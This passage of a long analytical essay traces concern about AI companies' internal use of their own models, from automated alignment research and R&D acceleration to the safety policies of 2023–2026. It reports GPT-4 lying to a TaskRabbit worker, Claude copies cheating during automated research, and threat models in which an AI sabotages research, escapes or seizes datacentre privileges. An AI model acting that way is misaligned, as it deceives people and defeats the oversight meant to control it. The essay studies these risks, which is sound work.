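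Models would also help people with the checking. OpenAI had trained a model to write critical comments on summaries, and people who read its comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped with summaries that other people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. This is encouraging, but a claim about a future model's behaviour is harder to check than a summary, because a reader can compare a summary with the original text, and there is no behaviour to compare the claim with until the model exists.

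During Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, discussion turned to exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Leike replied that the question was whether the rule held for the work they cared about, and maintained that it did for academic research, including alignment research.

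He may be right about much of it, since a researcher can rerun an experiment or test a training method on new data. But the hardest alignment questions concern what an AI would do if it had a real chance to take power, and a company can't safely give it that chance to find out.

### Work on the next model

An automated alignment researcher would work inside the company that built it, helping to train and test its own successors. OpenAI expected its systems to take over more and more of its alignment research, while humans reviewed the work. The AI might write training examples, score a new model's answers or search the model for dangerous behaviour, all before any customer saw it.

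Most of the earlier stories treat the AI's work inside the company as an opening for a takeover, but in OpenAI's plan that work is the main safety measure. The plan would also give a misaligned AI a new opportunity, because an AI that helps train and test the next model might pass on its own goals or approve a model that shares them. The company would have put it in charge of that work, so it would not have to seize the datacentre as Shlegeris's AI does.

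Leike hoped to limit the danger by giving the system a narrow job that would not require it to act in the real world or use the open internet. OpenAI also pointed out that language models, as first trained, were not independent agents with their own goals. That was a fair description in 2022, but companies have since built agents on top of these models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by August 2026 agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. The break-in at Hugging Face that July showed that a test environment may not contain such agents.

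In 2022 OpenAI planned to give outside alignment researchers access to any model that proved useful, and in 2023 it promised to share the new team's results widely. Outsiders with access to the models could do their own alignment research, but OpenAI's staff would still decide how much to rely on AI when they trained the next unreleased model.

### Can people trust its research?

Critics objected that a company must trust an AI before it can rely on the AI's alignment work. If OpenAI could reliably tell whether its first automated researcher was trustworthy, it would already have solved much of the problem it wanted the researcher to solve. Yudkowsky had argued in June 2022 that no AI could produce a plan that was powerful enough to save the world and that people could check before using. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team a year later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the money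 and attention but remained deeply sceptical. He could not see how the plan made the hard parts of alignment easier rather than harder.

OpenAI had conceded part of this in its 2022 plan. It wrote that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless properly aligned, and that in that case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems. In December 2022, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, Yudkowsky and his colleagues asked readers to write their own critiques of the plan. Leike replied that he would be excited to see more critiques.

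His main answer was that the system does not have to be fully aligned. It can withhold some of what it knows as long as it sometimes offers something useful, because people will judge the proposal and need not trust its source. He added that if people could not recognise a good proposal even with AI's help, they would have the same trouble with proposals from human researchers. This is a strong argument against leaving the work to humans, but a misaligned AI might want the project to fail, which human researchers seldom do.

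The objection covers two different failures. In the first, an AI might do research that is wrong but convincing, without meaning any harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its models might learn to tell people what they want to hear. Ordinary scientific precautions help against honest errors. If 5 of an AI's 100 results are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of errors, one wrong result gets through on average. A second group of reviewers that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes would have an 80% chance of catching it.

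An AI might also spoil research on purpose. It would then choose the kind of error that both groups miss and put it where it does the most damage, such as in a test for deception. The company could learn little about this risk from the 80% success rate, because reviewers measured it on errors that nobody had tried to hide. A footnote in OpenAI's 2023 announcement mentions that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. The team planned to deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods exposed them. This test is sensible, but a deliberately misaligned model may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident. In 2025 Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models to be very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument.

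Some people who liked Leike's plan still wanted humans to do a lot of alignment research first. One reader of his 2022 post considered AI systems that do alignment research a significant reason for optimism, but saw many ways in which handing over the work could fail. The reader also thought that doing a lot of alignment research might be the best way to prepare for automating it. This seems right, since the first automated researchers would need good human work to learn from, and reviewers would need to know what good work looks like.

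### How automated research speeds up progress

Another drawback Leike saw was that an AI that helps with alignment could closely resemble one that speeds up AI development in general, and might speed up general progress more than alignment. He expected companies to automate machine learning research anyway, as soon as their models were good enough, so he thought his plan might not change the overall pace. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish found this answer confusing. He wrote in 2023 that a company could in principle do the work safely, but only with considerable competence in security and operations. Without that competence, he argued, the pressure to sell products would lead the company to use its research tools to speed up everything.

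Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, modelled that acceleration in a 2023 report on "takeoff speeds", or how fast AI goes from useful to transformative. His model starts from "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train an AI with the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks that make up research on chips and software, which speeds up the research and increases effective compute further. The report measures takeoff from when AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. Davidson's middle estimate was about three years.

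Automating only some research tasks can still speed up research. In a simplified case, AI does half of all tasks in almost no time, and human researchers move to the other half and finish twice as fast. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks, they finish four times as fast, and at 90% they finish ten times as fast. The remaining human tasks limit the overall speed, so each further step in automation adds more speed than the last. Davidson's model also includes factors that slow research, such as the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the need for computing power to run experiments.

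In November 2026 METR estimated how much AI had already accelerated progress at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

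In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Suppose a third of progress used to come from more computing power for training and two-thirds from better software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that software progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour would therefore have to be about six times as effective (2.5 squared is 6.25).

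Cotra estimated that labour would have to be four to nine times as fast to double progress, then raised her estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated in April 2026 that about five times would be enough, while Anthropic had suggested a figure nearer 40. Because these estimates differ so much, it is unwise to convert employees' reports of their own productivity directly into a speed of AI progress.

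### The gap between internal and public models

Faster research also widens the gap between what a company uses and what the public can see. Suppose a company always releases a model six months after its staff start using it. At the old pace, the internal model is six months of progress ahead of the public one. If AI makes progress four times as fast, the same six-month delay puts the internal model ahead by what used to be two years of progress.

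| Speed of progress | Gap with a six-month delay, in former progress | Delay that would keep the gap at six months of former progress |
|---|---|---|
| Former pace | 6 months | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 3 months |
| Four times as fast | 2 years | 6 weeks |

The example assumes a constant speed, but the feedback Davidson describes would increase it. It also assumes a fixed delay, although a company might release sooner to earn money or later to keep its research advantage.

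OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months, so a delay of that length is realistic. At the doubled speed METR estimates, the same delay would now cover about as much progress as a year once did. Academics and government testers who can use only public models would be studying systems well behind the one the company was using to design the next generation. Safety researchers inside the company would have less time too. At four times the old pace, the company would make what was once a year's worth of progress during a three-month study of a model's alignment. Leike's plan could help, but only if AI speeds up alignment research about as much as it speeds up everything else.

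### Claude as an alignment researcher

By 2026 AI systems could do some alignment research on their own. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the question the Superalignment team had worked on in 2023. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model for an AI smarter than they are.

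The researchers measured the "performance gap recovered". For example, if the weak teacher scores 60% on a task and the strong model could score 80% with ideal training, a strong model that scores 75% after learning from the teacher has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude, which shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days and about 800 hours of combined work. The experiment cost about $18,000.

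The best method also worked on mathematics, scoring 0.94, and less well on programming, scoring 0.47. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training system, the researchers found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, so the result does not rule out better ones. It is still a mild case of research that looks excellent in experiments and then fails in real training. Some copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose that answer, ignoring the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

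In August 2026 Anthropic went further and asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery, in other models. Anthropic scored each kind with public tests and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score Claude's methods closed. Claude found methods that helped with all ten without harming the abilities Anthropic measured. The methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

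On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results. Anthropic treats the comparison mainly as a reason to have AI search for methods that people then refine.

The same study included an experiment close to the 2022 plan. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the measured gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5's best method used just over 2,000 training examples.

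The automated research improved a set of test scores. Anthropic chose problems with public benchmarks partly because a benchmark can measure whether a fix works without relying on a fallible human judge. This makes the automation safer, but it leaves out the problems behind the objection about trust, for which nobody has a reliable score. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the research, or 2.4%. The monitor was Opus 4.8, which had also done most of the research, so a fault that affected both roles might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning.

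OpenAI has broadened its goal from an automated alignment researcher to an automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, an "intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have the full researcher by March 2028, eight months after the deadline it set in 2023 for solving superintelligence alignment. The company admits that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace, and Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts share this fear.

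### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. It estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, a figure that Campbell (2026) put in the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

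A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic measured the share of its internal AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, messages and documents from July 2026. Claude investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. By August, it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

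The estimate is useful mainly for its direction, because Anthropic's own model did the grading. It also does not measure speed. If Claude had removed 26% of the work and contributed nothing else, the simplified calculation above would give a speed-up of only about 1.35. Claude's help with the other tasks presumably accounts for much of the rest of the speed-up.

Anthropic's oversight figures indicate how much of this work people can still check. In August, its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system blocked about 0.002% of them before they took effect. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 records a week for a closer look. It sends the 50 or so it ranks as most urgent to a human reviewer.

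## Tests, surveys and company policies in 2023

Until 2023, most warnings about the danger of AI inside the company developing it appeared in stories, blog posts and interviews. That year, similar concerns began to appear in test reports, research papers, company policies and government documents, some of them written with the help of the same people. Such documents may require a developer to act before or during training, before its own staff use a model, or before the public can. In 2023, many of these duties were tied to release, some to training, and very few to internal use.

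### GPT-4 inside OpenAI

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Some people had already used it without knowing, because the preview of Microsoft's new Bing search engine ran on GPT-4 from February. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and more than 50 eventually helped look for dangers.

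OpenAI's staff were also using the model, and *GPT-4*, the company's announcement of the release, reported "great impact" on customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. Staff also used GPT-4 to help people evaluate the output of AI systems, a step in Leike's plan that OpenAI described as the start of the second phase of its alignment strategy. So before the launch, GPT-4 was already writing some of OpenAI's code and helping with the oversight of AI, the two jobs that most worried the writers of 2022. OpenAI did not say when this use began or what the model had access to.

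### The Alignment Research Center's test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, was among the outsiders with early access to GPT-4. Its evaluations team, which later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without human help, both of which HQU does in Branwen's story.

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers then investigated whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money and a language model account, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. They gave it parts of this job as separate tasks, including tricking a particular person into giving up private information, installing another language model on a new server, hiding its traces on its current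 server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

In a task that became famous, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle. However, people had done much of the planning. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had provided the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone.

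ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. The model made things up, and its longer plans often broke down. But ARC had tested only early versions and could not fine-tune them, or train them further for the task. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both of which might have helped. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final version to reach a reliable judgement.

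OpenAI arranged ARC's test of GPT-4 to prepare for the launch, so the result could not protect the company during its earlier use of the model. If ARC had found that GPT-4 could copy itself, OpenAI's staff might already have been working with such a model for months. METR has since made a similar argument against relying on pre-release tests.

Testing early versions of GPT-4 revealed less about the product, but the result is more relevant to internal use because OpenAI's staff probably worked with similar versions in 2022. However, ARC was studying a different danger. It wanted to know whether GPT-4 could keep itself running on a server outside OpenAI, where it would have to pay its own costs. A model used inside the company already has computers and funding, and could do harm by hiding a flaw in the company's code, as in Shlegeris's scenario. None of the ARC tasks that OpenAI listed resembles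 this.

Security experts hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some security flaws if the code was short enough, but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was therefore probably too weak to take over OpenAI's computers, though this would have been harder to conclude when the first employee used the model.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about her team's work at ARC, Beth Barnes said she hoped someone would establish whether potentially dangerous systems were safe before companies built them, and certainly before the systems had internet access. Checks done before a model exists have to rely on smaller models and forecasts.

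### Testing for extreme risks

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues in May 2023, includes such checks in its plan. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC, universities and policy organisations, and included Christiano and Kokotajlo. The paper defines extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It recommends that developers test both whether a model could do such harm and whether it is inclined to. Developers should assume the worst about a model's inclinations, and judge the danger by its abilities, until they have strong evidence about those inclinations.

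"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists dangerous abilities that include much of what the AI does in the earlier stories. A model might hide subtle bugs in code while working as a coding assistant, build new AI systems, or know who has administrative access to its servers. It might escape from its computer by exploiting a security weakness or by winning over an engineer.

Shevlane and colleagues tied most of a developer's duties to training and deployment. They said a developer should test weaker models for early warning signs before a large training run. It should then test the new model at regular intervals during the run, and delay or pause if the results are worrying enough. Before deployment, it should assess whether the model is safe to use and what safeguards it needs. They defined deployment as making a model available for use, for example in a product or through an interface for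 outside programmers.

A 2023 paper with authors from three leading AI companies mentioned internal use in one sentence, at the end of its discussion of deployment. It said that even internal deployments of highly capable models, "notably as coding assistants for AI researchers and engineers", could require tests beforehand, covering both the model's alignment and abilities such as inserting subtle vulnerabilities into code. This is close to Shlegeris's warning of a year earlier, but "could require" is much weaker than the paper's recommendations for training and release.

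Their security advice also applies inside the company. Developers should treat the model itself as a possible attacker, alongside employees and outside hackers. They should monitor whether its code suggestions would make a system less secure, and require two people to authorise any change to the computers used to build and run models. A second reviewer might catch a hidden flaw like the one in Shlegeris's scenario, if they could recognise it.

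"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" acknowledges that a model may behave well in a test because it knows it is being tested. It also warns that in the long run the field might select for training methods that produce deceptive models, much as Magma's training does in Cotra's story. Suppose developers try 100 training methods, of which 80 produce aligned models and 20 produce misaligned ones. Half of the misaligned models pass the tests. If the developers abandon every method whose model fails, 90 methods remain, and the share that produce misaligned models falls from 20% to about 11%. The tests have reduced the risk, but they can't detect any of the misaligned models that are left.

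### What experts thought about internal use

In the same month, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported a survey that included a question about internal deployment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. The researchers invited 92 experts and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half the respondents worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and most of the others at universities, think tanks and non-profits. They rated 50 statements about what these companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

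One survey statement was that the companies should "treat internal deployments (e.g. using models for writing code) similarly to external deployments" and that, in particular, "they should perform a pre-deployment risk assessment". Of the 36 people who answered this optional question, 10 strongly agreed, 18 somewhat agreed, 4 were neutral, 2 somewhat disagreed, 1 strongly disagreed and 1 did not know. Excluding the person who did not know, the average was 0.97 on a scale from −2 to 2. Although 78% agreed with the statement, it ranked 45th of the 50.

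| What companies should do | Average score | Strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 92% |
| Assess risks before training | 1.65 | 78% |
| Pause training if they detect dangerous capabilities | 1.61 | 75% |
| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 0.97 | 28% |

Nearly all respondents supported assessing risks before deployment, but support was much weaker for applying the same standard to a company's own use. The statement on internal use proposed similar treatment, so some respondents may have wanted lighter checks rather than none. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so their survey leaves this unclear. Still, the idea of treating internal use similarly was familiar enough in the spring of 2023 to be one of the survey's 50 statements. Asked what was missing from the list, one respondent proposed that companies track and report how well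 their models could automate AI research.

### Accidents inside organisations

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, listed organisational risks as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competition and AI that escapes control. They compared AI developers with the organisations behind the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They warned that a developer might accidentally leak a dangerous model, lose it to thieves, neglect safety research or silence employees who raised concerns.

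OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019. A change to its code reversed the sign of the reward during a training run, so training strengthened the responses that human judges would have liked least. The language model learned to write sexually explicit text, but nobody was harmed. The researchers were asleep at the time, as Branwen's researcher is when his experiment goes wrong, and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

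Hendrycks and colleagues recommended internal and external audits, several layers of defence and the best available information security. They did not tie these measures to a launch date, which makes sense for leaks and theft, since both become possible as soon as the model exists. Their argument also goes beyond the takeover stories, because an organisation with poor safety habits could cause a disaster with a model that has no goals of its own.

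### Anthropic's and OpenAI's first policies

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), which addresses the risks of increasingly capable models. These include deliberate misuse, such as terrorism, and models that cause destruction by acting on their own against their designers' intentions. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels and requires stricter safeguards at higher levels, an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Biologists already know which germs belong in their highest category, but nobody had yet built the models that would need the highest AI levels, and Anthropic compared its task to building an aeroplane while flying it.

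Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely having one, which it called containment risks. For example, a thief might steal a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, or a model might escape on its own during internal use. The policy also counted misuse by employees as a deployment risk, which made it unusually explicit about internal use for its time.

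Even so, Anthropic tied its safeguards against escape to training. It promised to test a model for the abilities of the next level each time the model's effective compute (a measure combining computing and efficiency) grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. If a model was approaching the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause. As long as the tests worked, a model would then already have the right protection when it went into internal use.

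OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI would rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including hacking and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would test a model each time its effective compute doubled. A 16-fold increase would therefore require four tests, compared with two under Anthropic's rule of testing at each fourfold increase, if that rule were applied alone.

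OpenAI then set one limit for deployment, which the framework defined as release for use outside the company, and a higher one for development. With its safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below before OpenAI could deploy it, and high or below before OpenAI could develop it further. A model that scored high could therefore be too dangerous to release while OpenAI's staff went on working with it. OpenAI (2025) listed the same limits in a February update on its voluntary commitments.

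The gap mattered most for autonomy. One way for a model to score "high" was to be able to do open-ended machine learning work on a company's real code and take a significant step towards improving itself. Such a model would be most useful, and perhaps most dangerous, inside OpenAI. To score "critical", it would have to be able to do something like carry out AI research entirely on its own or escape OpenAI's existing security. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz was pleased that the framework existed and found it better than he had expected, but he thought the thresholds for a critical score, and for a high score in autonomy, were too high.

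| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tests at each fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months, with a pause if safeguards lag behind | Tests at each doubling of effective compute, and no further development above "high" |
| Storage | Security that rises with the model's level | Stronger security for models that score "high" before safeguards |
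| Internal use | Escape and misuse by staff among the listed risks | No separate limit, so mostly the rules for development |
| Release | Safeguards for the model's level, including expert attempts at misuse from the third level | Only models that score "medium" or below |

OpenAI's rule for storing models reduced the danger. Once a model scored high for risk before safeguards were added, or OpenAI expected it to, the company had to strengthen its security and might restrict access to a small group of named people. These measures would help most against theft and escape, and less against a model that misused the access its job required.

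Both policies were voluntary, and each company judged its own results. Anthropic also said it might loosen its restrictions considerably in an emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help stop. This resembles the last resort Karnofsky described a year earlier and carries the same risk of bias.

Later summaries can omit these details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That phrase alone does not make clear whether "deploy" includes Anthropic's own use.

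### The White House on release and training

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test new systems before release, and to publish reports on the abilities and limits of major new models when they released them. Testers were to consider whether a model could copy itself, as ARC had done with GPT-4.

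One commitment did apply before release. The companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, limit access to employees who needed them for their work, and watch for insider threats. These measures mainly defended against people who might steal or leak a model. A company could keep all these promises and still let an untested model work on its own code for months.

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order directing the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful general models. The companies had to report their current and planned training, the security around it, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. These duties applied whether or not a company meant to release the model.

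Until the department set its own threshold, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times what the research group Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4. The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human control through deception, a central worry of Cotra's and Shulman's. Its threshold had the same weakness as the reporting limit in Branwen's story, because a developer could stay just below it. But a threshold low enough to catch every dangerous experiment would also require reports on many harmless ones.

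The order gave the government information about unreleased models, but it did not require companies to get permission to train them or set separate conditions for using them internally. Officials could have learned about a model from the reports well before the public did, but not necessarily what it was doing inside the company. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The case for gradual release

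OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI would be safer than a sudden one in "Planning for AGI and beyond", published in February 2023, less than three weeks before GPT-4's launch. This was close to the opposite of the view that if a model is dangerous before release, it is safer to release it later. He thought that if companies released a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, people could see for themselves what AI does well and badly, and governments and the economy would have time to adjust. Companies could also learn from mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low, instead of having to get everything right the first time.

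GPT-4 provides some evidence that releasing models can help a developer make later ones safer. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to make GPT-4 less likely to invent facts. In OpenAI's own tests, the released version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding such errors in general questions, and 29 points higher when it had to rely on a text it had been given. OpenAI also used records of how people had used earlier models to make GPT-4 harder to trick into breaking its rules. A company that had kept every model secret would have had far fewer examples to learn from.

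Altman's argument also counts against long periods of private use. If a company keeps its best models internal for two years and then releases one, the public has to adapt to two years of progress at once. Many people who worry about internal deployment also dislike such a gap between internal and public models, even if they disagree with Altman about how fast companies should go.

But early release may push competitors to hurry. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect this pressure, and they predicted that either a quieter launch or another six months' delay would reduce it. With that delay, OpenAI would have had the trained model for about 13 months before release. A delay could slow the race between companies but also give one of them a longer private lead, unless that company also limited its own use of the model.

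Public use also reveals some dangers better than others. Millions of users will find factual errors and ways around a model's rules. They are less likely to discover whether it would sabotage its developer's code, because they do not give it the access it has inside the company. Staff also use each model to some extent before its release, so what developers learn from the public comes too late to help those staff with that model, though it can help with the next one.

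Altman wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits, and that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. He also thought independent review might become important before companies trained future systems. His case for gradual release was therefore compatible with checks during training, but he did not say how companies should handle a model between training and release.

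### Internal use in later policies

OpenAI partly closed the gap in its rules when it revised them in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reaches the critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. It also covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. For models at the lower "high" threshold, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* still describes the safeguards as required before deployment.

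A rule that took effect only at release would never have applied to the research model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and lists loss of control among the risks it manages. The California law, passed in 2025, explicitly requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of AI, including the risk that a model might get around the company's oversight. Previously, this duty depended on how a company worded its voluntary policy.

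Anthropic has also reorganised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The main sections of version 3.4, which took effect in July, cover recommendations for the whole industry, plans for improving safety, published risk reports and outside review of those reports. The safety levels at the centre of the 2023 policy now appear in an appendix. Regular reports can track a model that stays inside the company for a long time, which a single test before launch can't do.

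In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after each new frontier model is ready for internal use before using it to help improve future AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes this wait among voluntary steps to slow the development of the most capable AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait is meant to slow down AI that improves itself, and it may become longer over time.

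Most policies of 2023 left this event out, though Karnofsky and Cotra had thought this kind of work would set off very rapid progress. The two-week wait is short, and would have covered about 7% of the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Anthropic's researchers can also keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the company gives up only the new model's improvements over the old one during the wait.

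Whether the 14-day wait makes Anthropic safer will depend on how the company uses it. Its 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview missed the worst behaviour, and two weeks of similar tests might do no better. But the wait applies only to research that makes AI more capable. If employees use a new model for other work during those two weeks, Anthropic could study how the model behaves before letting it help build its successor.

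In the same announcement, Amodei paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's safeguards against misuse improve. The pause may protect the public, but it could also mean that Anthropic uses new models for longer before outsiders can study them.

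## How much the later concern owes to this writing

Many of the dangers in the policy papers and laws of 2025 and 2026 already appear in the stories and posts of 2021 to 2023. This overlap does not show that the later writers borrowed them, because people can think of the same danger separately, especially one as simple as an AI misusing the access its job gives it. Better evidence of influence comes from what the later writers cited, how closely their arguments match the earlier ones, and who worked on both.

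### What the policy papers cite

METR's short essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues against relying mainly on tests carried out just before release. Such tests suit cars, toys and medical devices, which mostly endanger the people who use them. While still inside the company, a powerful AI model could harm people who have never used it. Thieves might steal its weights, or employees might misuse it. A misaligned model might sabotage research, copy its weights out of the company, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. Some of this could happen even during training. METR added that a company can end the risks of using a model by stopping, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

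METR still wanted companies to test before release. It also wanted them to forecast what their next models could do, secure their weights before developing stronger models, and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

The essay doesn't mention any of the takeover stories. It mentions OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example of the approach METR wanted to change.

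Apollo Research published its report on internal deployment three months later and introduced it as "the first report of its kind". The bibliography includes Good's 1965 paper and four works from 2023: Davidson's takeoff model, Carlsmith's study of scheming, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" and OpenAI's Superalignment announcement. It omits Cotra's 2022 scenario and Shlegeris's post of the same year. Yet in one threat scenario, Stix and colleagues describe an AI taking "data center root privileges". This is very close to Shlegeris's example, and they give no source for it.

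Later policy papers mostly cite other recent policy papers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* has 25 references, including Apollo's report and one from IAPS, but none to the takeover writing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites the same two reports for the claim that models can do harm before public release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) cite four works, all from 2025 or 2026, for the claim that internal models pose distinctive risks. One is METR's essay, which they credit to Lawrence Chan. For particular dangers they go back to 2023, citing "Model evaluation for extreme risks" on misuse and a paper co-written by Shlegeris on sabotage.

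These omissions are weaker evidence than they look, because the papers are not independent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* thanks Delaney and one of Apollo's authors for comments, and Delaney and colleagues thank that Apollo author and Joe Kwon, who co-wrote *Internal Deployment Gaps*. Once Apollo's report existed, anyone in this small group could cite it instead of looking for something older.

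An author may also have read a work without citing it. Policy writers, for example, might prefer not to cite forum posts. Apollo more likely omitted Shlegeris's 2022 post because his newer posts had replaced it, since Apollo's bibliography includes two of his texts from 2024, at least one of which first appeared on LessWrong.

### From a forum post to a policy term

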